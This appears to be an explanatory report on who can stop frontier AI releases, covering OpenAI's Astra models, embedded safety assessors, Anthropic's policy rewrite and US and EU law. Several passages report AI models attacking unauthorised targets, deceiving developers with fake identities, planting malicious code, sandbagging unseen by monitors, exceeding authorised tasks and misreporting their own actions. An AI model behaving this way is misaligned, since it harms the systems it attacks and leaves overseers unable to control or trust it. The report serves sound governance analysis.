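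OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking exercises like those its models were working on when they broke into Hugging Face. Each exercise contained a honeypot, a tempting target that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so the figures don't show how often either model would misbehave in normal use.

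On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that in simulations the released Astra had made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In these simulations, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and added malicious code to open-source projects. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model often seemed to realise it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. These results don't strictly contradict OpenAI's, because the tests were different, but whoever approved Astra on the strength of OpenAI's tests had an incomplete picture.

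The approver also accepted a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers told the model to deliberately underperform on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI called model alignment its primary protection and monitoring an additional layer, and argued that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier model.

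OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that without proper safeguards these functions could make attackers more effective, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company warned customers that the new protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It also had to pay for extra computing to monitor all external use of the model with tools.

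By 11 September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The delay therefore probably cost OpenAI some revenue, although the company might not have had the computing power to serve many more customers in August.

In its four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI did not say who decided to slow the model down or release it, and did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. If OpenAI followed its framework, the advisory group made a recommendation and the chief executive or a designee accepted it, but OpenAI did not confirm either step in the posts.

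### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

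Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the new model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human assistance. That improvement may have been part of the problem. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

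*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and one of how it reported its own actions. The two faults are worse together than either is alone, because a user who relies on the model's report may never learn that it went beyond its authorised tasks.

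Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI does not seem to have published the pass mark or GPT-6.1's scores, so outsiders can't tell whether it narrowly failed. It is also unclear which standard Jain meant. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, not for honesty. Jain may have been referring to OpenAI's statement in September that models with Astra's cyber abilities needed a very high standard of alignment.

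Jain explained the decision in public but may not have made it. Beaumont reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, which suggests that the objection started below the company's leadership. In the quoted remarks, Jain does not name the person who accepted the objection, or mention the advisory group or the board committee. The committee may have been involved, but this was not one of the two delays that Kolter described in court in May.

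The timing was embarrassing, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier and two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so holding back an improved version did less harm to its business than it would have if the company had nothing new to sell.

OpenAI planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. In November it said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Customers who had expected a new version in October waited a few weeks longer, and the model they got may have been a corrected version of the cancelled one.

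### Whether anyone overruled a chief executive

These cases show that a frontier developer can stop a release shortly before launch, even while competing for customers and preparing to sell shares. It is unclear from them what would happen at Fellgate, where the chief executive wants to launch Heron but the safety committee wants to wait.

There is no public sign that either company's chief executive wanted one of these releases and lost the argument. Siddiqui reported that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Amodei personally announced Anthropic's pause in general releases. When a chief executive already favours caution, an adviser with no power and an officer with a binding veto will appear equally effective, so outsiders can learn very little from a stopped release about who could have insisted on it.

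There may have been fierce arguments that neither company has disclosed. If OpenAI's researchers changed their leaders' minds about GPT-6.1, the advisory system worked. That would also be a clear improvement on OpenAI's handling of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, when it trusted good numbers over its testers' unease. But GPT-6.1's bad numbers made an objection easier to argue. Fellgate's biologist has a harder case to make, because Heron's safeguards stopped 394 of 400 attempts and the objection concerns an attack that those tests didn't include.

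A documented disagreement would be better evidence, such as one where the advisory group recommended waiting, the chief executive refused and the board committee ordered a delay. OpenAI could reveal such cases by publishing the group's recommendation for each major release or cancellation, even months later. If the recommendations always matched the decisions, that would also be informative, though the advisers might just have learned what the chief executive would accept.

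### Whether a company should make the decision

Jackson thought OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 but called it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson's broader objection, which would apply even to a company with a perfect record, is that every developer profits from having the best model on the market, and one company's restraint gives its competitors a chance to get ahead. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

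Jackson objected to letting a developer approve a release alone. One reader replied that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. That is a good defence of OpenAI's right to cancel GPT-6.1, but Jackson was not arguing that anyone should have forced the company to launch it. A government could require its own approval for a release and still leave every developer free not to release a model.

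A stronger reply is that developers know their models best. OpenAI's staff found the problems with GPT-6.1 before any customer could use it. An outside official would have needed the same tests, access to the model and enough experience to interpret the results, and might have taken months. The official would also have relied on the developer for much of the evidence, as the FAA relied on Boeing.

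But a developer's knowledge is a reason to make it supply the evidence, not necessarily to let it decide alone. The British tests of GPT-6 Astra also suggest that outsiders can find problems that a developer's own tests miss. The best argument for company control is probably the practical one that no outside body was ready to take over the decision in September 2026, and OpenAI could not have waited for one before cancelling GPT-6.1.

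In September OpenAI said it would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. It later published a post, written with Altman and Brockman, proposing that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before their models exceed agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and said that its own pauses had hurt its competitive position. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

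## Checks from outside: reviewers, staff reports, law and governments

Fellgate's biologist has until Tuesday to find someone outside the company who can stop Heron's launch. An outside reviewer, a state regulator or the federal government might take an interest. Whether that helps depends on how much of the evidence they see, whether they act before the launch, and what they can do if Fellgate disagrees.

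### What outside testers could do before 2026

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of some models to test before release. For GPT-5, these groups tested how long the model could work alone, whether it would deceive its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. Their results supplement OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI decides how much weight to give them.

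Outside testers can still improve how a company measures risk. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's risk testing for gpt-oss, its models with downloadable weights, and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI fully adopted eight, including five of the urgent ones. It only partly adopted the sixth urgent one, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High risk. OpenAI did not share its risk thresholds or the reasoning behind them, so METR could not check how much risk the company was prepared to accept.

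Another problem is that outside groups have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers don't see if they have access only to the finished model.

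METR designed the assessment behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) to be repeated periodically rather than before each release. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, after the companies had approved which non-public information it could include. Periodic assessment suits the risks of internal use, but it also means that companies don't have to wait for the result before releasing a model.

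### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

OpenAI published its own principles a day later. One of them gives the company time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give software makers time to fix flaws too, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But if the model is already on sale, its users are meanwhile exposed to a risk that only the company and the assessor know about.

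The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November consists of pilots with four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of the monitors.
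- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is checking how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire is examining the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the role to contract work and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. OpenAI's rules for the programme include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A possible takeover shows why these rules are needed, since an assessor's owners may not want to offend a future buyer.

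Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the pilot's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts of past training and testing, and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each team member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

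Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it requested and was refused. It cannot publish anything about models that exist only inside OpenAI.

That last rule matters a great deal for release decisions. Heron is available only inside Fellgate until Tuesday. If an assessor there found the hole in the monitoring on Friday, the same terms would bar them from warning the public until Fellgate had released the model.

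Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. This could partly make up for its apparent lack of technical staff, although a report delivered after six weeks is of little use if OpenAI has already released the model.

### Talking to employees

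Apollo's terms show how hard it could be for an assessor to use what employees say. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

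Suppose Fellgate had the same rules and the biologist was not on the list. If the biologist approached an assessor on Friday afternoon, the assessor would have to tell Fellgate, and management would then know who was worried and whom they had tried to tell. The rule has a legitimate purpose, because without it an employee could reveal trade secrets the assessor doesn't need to know. But it will mostly discourage people who have something awkward to report.

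The rule about publication would do less damage in this case. The assessor could open several accounts, send Heron the pieces of a dangerous request and see whether the monitoring detected it. It would be much harder to establish independently that an executive had dismissed a warning in a meeting.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but he had also been its technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that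 no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### The dispute with Apollo

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to study training, testing and internal use.

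Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access that OpenAI had intended to give. He also said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while talks were continuing, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

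Both sides may be describing the same offer, since Chen's phrase "initial access" allows for more access later. But Nightingale's researchers thought the access was too narrow for Apollo to assess the claims it had come to test. If they are right, Apollo could finish its four months without finding a problem and still be able to say very little about whether OpenAI's models are safe.

Apollo complained publicly in the dispute because it had no power to insist. But it had secured the right to explain the limits of its work. That right may prove more useful than some of its access, because when a company cites an outside assessment, readers will now know how little the assessors saw.

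None of the published terms allows an assessor to stop a release or requires OpenAI to wait for an assessor's report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that such evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on decisions. An embedded assessor still sees far more than a tester who gets the finished model a week before launch, and could help a board or regulator prepared to act on the assessor's findings.

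### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's reviewers judge whether the evidence in a Risk Report, which the company writes, supports the report's conclusions. They do this when the Responsible Scaling Policy requires a review or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

METR did an early version of this in 2025, when it reviewed a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its developer's work. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but disagreed with some of the arguments and evidence. This disagreement was useful because an argument that reaches the right answer for a weak model may fail for the next one, and Anthropic had time to improve its reasoning.

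On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic's use of AI to significantly speed up the development of new models. NPR reported that the assessment had raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to having AI build its successors without people. Some observers called for new regulation. Five days later, Anthropic said in a stock market disclosure that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. The timing does not prove that METR caused the disclosure, but a company would find it awkward to stay silent after an outside group had published its own assessment.

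Neither review gave METR any power over a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, at most AI laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

### Reports from staff and Anthropic's list of its own lapses

Employees see problems earlier than outside reviewers do, and they do not need to negotiate access. Anthropic has a separate policy for staff who think the company is breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy. It revised this reporting policy internally in February 2026 and published the new version in March. The new version adds reporting channels, protects people who use them from retaliation, and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

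The informal route may be the most useful part, because many people who would not formally accuse their employer over something they are unsure about would still ask a question. Fellgate's biologist, for example, does not know whether a gap in the monitoring breaks the safety framework or is just a bad idea.

Noncompliance reports, though, cover only broken rules. Under rules like OpenAI's, the chief executive could launch Heron over the biologist's objection without breaking any, so the biologist might think the decision was wrong but would have no violation to report.

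In October 2024 Anthropic also published a short list of times when it had not followed its policy to the letter:

- It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some placeholder tests of how well a model works alone without also updating the policy, which arguably required that.
- Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.
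- Tests in one area had not been designed to confirm the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic concluded that none of these lapses had posed more than a minimal risk. That is plausible for a three-day delay. The third lapse is more concerning, because a test that underestimates a model's capabilities can lead the company to skip safeguards the model needs. Anthropic thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely and began tracking such gaps.

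Anthropic's other remedies mostly changed the policy. The company extended the interval between tests from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush, and clarified the wording. It also noted in the new policy that its methods could not yet predict the safety margin with confidence. Each change had a reasonable explanation, but a company that judges its own lapses can always conclude that the rule was the problem. An outside compliance reviewer, which Anthropic's policy now provides for about once a year, is less likely to reach that conclusion.

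Still, publishing the list was better than most of the alternatives, because readers could compare the lapses with the policy and judge whether Anthropic had been too lenient with itself.

### A named owner for each decision

In *Who Can Say No?*, from October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to make the people behind these decisions easier to identify. They would ask every developer who inside the company can stop a model, and who answers for approving it. A satisfactory answer has to contain four things:

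- **A named decision owner.** It has to be a person, because a committee or job title cannot explain afterwards why it accepted a risk.
- **A date** when the arrangement came or will come into force.
- **A number** that somebody else can check, such as how many decisions the company changed after a challenge.
- **A tested stop**, meaning that someone has used the power to stop a model or tried it out in front of independent observers. If neither has happened, the company should admit it.

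OpenAI's posts about Astra would rate reasonably well for giving dates but would fail to identify who owned the decision, because they named nobody. OpenAI did exercise a stop when it paused internal work.

Before acting on each important decision, the company would also record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they argued, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company would later add what happened. A supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would get a summary naming the decision owner but not the challenger.

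In Heron's case, the public would learn that Fellgate's chief executive had approved the launch despite a challenge. The supervisor would keep the biologist's name confidential. The chief executive would know on Monday that this summary was coming, and that might be enough to make a week's delay appealing.

Fellgate could name a junior manager as the owner and carry on as before. The proposal therefore requires the owner to be someone senior, whom the company cannot replace to hide who was responsible. It also covers earlier choices, such as which tests to run. A company could still record the biologist's objection after the decision, to make it look as though it had listened. The proposal acknowledges this risk, and an outside supervisor would need to see the record's timestamps to detect it.

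A developer could start publishing these answers without waiting for its competitors. Publication would not give the supervisor power to stop Heron. That power would require a contract with the company, and eventually a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe both but ask only for publication now, which makes their proposal easy to adopt but fairly weak on its own.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require developers to write down how they manage severe risks. The European code of practice is voluntary, but developers usually use it to show that they comply with the parts of the AI Act that cover their most capable models.

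| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Internal governance | Publish how the company makes sure it follows its framework | Similar to California | Assign responsibility for managing, overseeing and checking risks |
| Accepting risk | Review risks and safeguards when deciding on release or extensive internal use | Similar to California | Set criteria in advance, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
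| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Staff who report risks | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | General labour law applies | No retaliation against staff who inform the regulator |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

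None of the three requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. California requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it launches, and Europe's regulator receives a longer, confidential one.

For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. A chief executive could treat $1 million as a small cost of launching on time, though the publicity would probably be a greater concern.

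Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power the American states lack, and can fine a developer that does not comply. This is a fairly strong government override, but it applies only to the European market, and the Commission would normally use it only after a release.

California's whistleblower protection would help Fellgate's biologist more than the state's fines would. The law covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of the most serious incidents. They can go to the state's attorney general if they reasonably believe that their employer's conduct creates a specific and substantial danger to the public, and Fellgate could not lawfully punish the biologist for such a report. The company's anonymous internal channel is slower. Fellgate would have to update the biologist monthly on its investigation,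 but it could wait up to three months to tell its directors about the report, and it could release two successors to Heron in that time.

The attorney general could then seek a fine, but SB 53 does not provide for an order to hold back the model.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so some of the vague wording in these documents becomes a legal problem. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

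OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model misbehaving on its own, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber abilities with the ability to work independently over long periods, and its tests suggested this model lacked the second ability. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

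OpenAI's reading of the wording was possible, but it depended on indirect tests because the company had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy. Given the doubts about both the wording and the tests, a cautious company would probably have chosen more safeguards. California's attorney general does not seem to have announced any action over the complaint.

The case exposes a perverse incentive in the law for developers to keep their safety promises vague. A watchdog will find it much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards than a promise to use specific ones. Careful lawyers will advise companies to promise less if regulators enforce only what companies have promised.

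### The order against Claude Fable 5

The federal government has intervened much more forcefully than any of these laws provides for, and with less explanation. Developers can voluntarily submit models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for testing before release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers that too little for systematic testing. Transformer had already criticized the state of government testing in April, in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

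On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, so it is odd that this one also cut off American customers. A likely explanation is that an AI company cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign, so it has to cut off everyone to be certain of complying.

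According to Sexton, the directive came after another company found a jailbreak for Fable and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety testing. It did not follow from a systematic evaluation. According to the headline of a Wall Street Journal article that Sexton cites, talks between Amazon's chief executive and the government led to the crackdown. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic but also develops its own models.

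The government had lifted the restrictions by 20 August, when Sexton's memo appeared, so the suspension lasted less than ten weeks. Officials did not explain why they ended it or what had made the model safe enough.

The directive shows that an outsider with legal force behind it can stop a frontier model. It was an override rather than a veto, since Anthropic had already released Fable 5. It was also a poor safety check, because Anthropic could not have known beforehand what standard its model had to meet, and other developers could not learn from the outcome how to avoid the same treatment. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and faced no such order, and asks whether the administration was punishing Anthropic after its falling-out with the Department of War. The government may have had a better reason, but nobody outside it can check.

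The government took a softer approach with OpenAI that month, asking the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Such a request needs no statute, and a company can legally refuse it. But a company that knows the government can suspend a model overnight may feel pressure to agree. An informal request also leaves less for a court or the public to examine than a written order does.

### Whether governments should vet models before release

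Sexton wants the United States to require an independent evaluation of every new frontier model before launch and to block the release of any model that fails. Cars, medicines and nuclear technology already need some form of clearance. Developers can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time, and those whose models would fail are the most likely to do so.

A better argument for Sexton's scheme is that the government showed in June that it can block a frontier model, so the practical choice is between a power with published rules and one without them. Under the scheme, officials would have to judge every developer by the same process, explain their decisions as far as security allowed, and set time limits on any block. Fellgate's chief executive might even prefer this to having Heron blocked three days after launch because a competitor had called the White House.

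But a formal veto could also be abused. A president who wanted to hurt a company could pressure the agency that vets its models, and the agency's decision would look more respectable than an unexplained directive. Sexton acknowledges this danger and notes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision, while AI developers release models every few months. A slow review would delay useful models and could keep a safer replacement off the market.

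OpenAI has objected that the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and has argued that hosting outside organisations such as Apollo is a better option, Faisal reports. The objection is fair, given CAISI's budget. The case for outside organisations looked weaker after Apollo said it could not get the access it needed, because a company that limits what its assessors see cannot also offer them as a replacement for a regulator. Sexton proposes a budget of at least $100 million a year to fix the lack of capacity.

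Congress has considered a compromise, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, the government would license private auditors called Independent Verification Organizations. An auditor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

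Private auditors could probably hire specialists faster than an agency can, and their evaluations would be more independent of the White House. But the developers would pay them, so an auditor that objected too often might lose clients. The Secretary would also still make the final decision, which leaves it open to political influence. Sexton's most telling criticism is that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model before the auditor's deadline for reporting it.

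A stronger law would have to specify what happens if the reviewers run out of time. Suppose Fellgate has to submit Heron 30 days before launch. If models are approved automatically when the deadline passes, an understaffed agency will let dangerous ones through unread. If they can't launch until the agency approves them, it will hold up every model in its queue, and companies will press Congress to abolish the agency. A reasonable compromise would let the agency extend the deadline once, for a short period, if it gives written reasons. But this would work only if the agency had enough biologists to understand page 41.

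## How commercial pressure weakens a check

Fellgate's chief executive could get Heron launched while leaving the risk officer's veto in the framework. The chief executive could amend the framework to give the officer fewer grounds for refusal, cite a competitor with weaker safeguards, or move the testers to other teams. The officer might also judge Heron leniently because of a large personal shareholding in Fellgate.

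### Amending the rule

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example, because the company gave competition as its main reason. GovAI explains that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment but did not weaken the safeguards already in use.

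The old commitment included an exception in a footnote. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pause had therefore depended on rivals' actions for 16 months before the rewrite.

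The table compares the old commitments with those in version 3.4, the current policy.

| Situation | Before the rewrite | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless a rival is going ahead without equivalent ones | No general duty to pause, though Anthropic may choose to |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | No separate rule | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
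| Every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | No separate rule | Delay until Anthropic matches their safeguards |
| One rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | No separate rule | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Protecting weights from state-backed hackers | Required at a higher level of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |

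A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The two remaining commitments to delay would therefore not cover Heron, whose main danger is biological. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, but GovAI found it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep that promise.

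Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it the same day in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed hackers by then without pausing, possibly for years. The prospect of a pause also pressured staff to argue that a model had not crossed a threshold, which made the testing less honest.

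Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic had switched on stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and similar weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky argued that a company that paused on such evidence would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

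Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. Critics replied that Anthropic's own staff had encouraged that belief. One said that employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times, and another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky had seen few specific examples. The critics' more basic objection was that a company has not really committed to a pause if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answered that changing the policy had taken a year of hard work. That effort makes the policy harder to change, but a company can still change it without convincing anyone outside.

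Karnofsky and GovAI were probably right that Anthropic would not have paused, but this supports the critics' doubts about the old rule. The rule gave the RSO clear grounds to refuse a release, and Anthropic removed it when following it looked likely to become expensive. GovAI also suggested less burdensome commitments that Anthropic could have added, such as board approval for models above a certain capability, and competition is a weaker justification for leaving those out.

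### Making the rule depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area" if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

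The same framework also lets OpenAI take rivals into account less conspicuously. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". If a rival's safeguards are weak, the group could therefore judge OpenAI's sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standard.

Anthropic makes recommendations for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If it has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Because the delay depends on what Anthropic believes about its rivals, an impressive announcement from one of them might be enough to end it. However, Anthropic's board and trustees must approve any case for going ahead that relies heavily on arguments about rivals. OpenAI's framework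 has no similar requirement.

These clauses have the same sensible purpose as Google's rule about rival models, since holding Heron back protects almost nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But this reasoning becomes a problem when several companies follow it.

Suppose Fellgate and two competitors all have OpenAI's clause. One competitor, in a hurry, breaks its own rules and releases a model whose safeguards fail in 40 of 400 attempts. Fellgate's safeguards on Heron fail in only 6, so it could relax them until they fail in 35, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. The third company could do the same. If everyone measured honestly, both companies would stop before their safeguards became as weak as the first company's, because the clause requires them to stay more protective. But each company chooses its own tests and knows less about its rivals' safeguards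 than about its own. If Fellgate and the third company each believed that the other was laxer, both could keep relaxing their safeguards.

The result would also be hard to reverse. Once all three models were about equally weak, the company that started the decline could truthfully say that fixing its own model would achieve little, because attackers would use another. This is inference, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have announced relying on such a clause to weaken its safeguards.

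A promise to match stricter rivals can depend on what other companies disclose. Anthropic's second commitment to delay applies only if it has strong evidence about every competitor that has a highly capable model or soon will, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

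Anthropic's policy used to start from strict safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals were lax. The rewritten policy starts from a lower level and promises more only if rivals do more or Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. When it can't tell, the weaker safeguards stay in place, whereas under the old policy uncertainty about competitors was a reason to keep the stricter ones.

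### Reorganising the checkers

A company can also keep its approval rule but reorganize the people who supply the evidence. The disputed changes to OpenAI's Preparedness team may be an example. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to IT之家's Chinese summary of that report, *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), the team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February and would now study the effects of self-improving AI.

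OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web had published its own article without asking OpenAI for comment, and later said it should have asked. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

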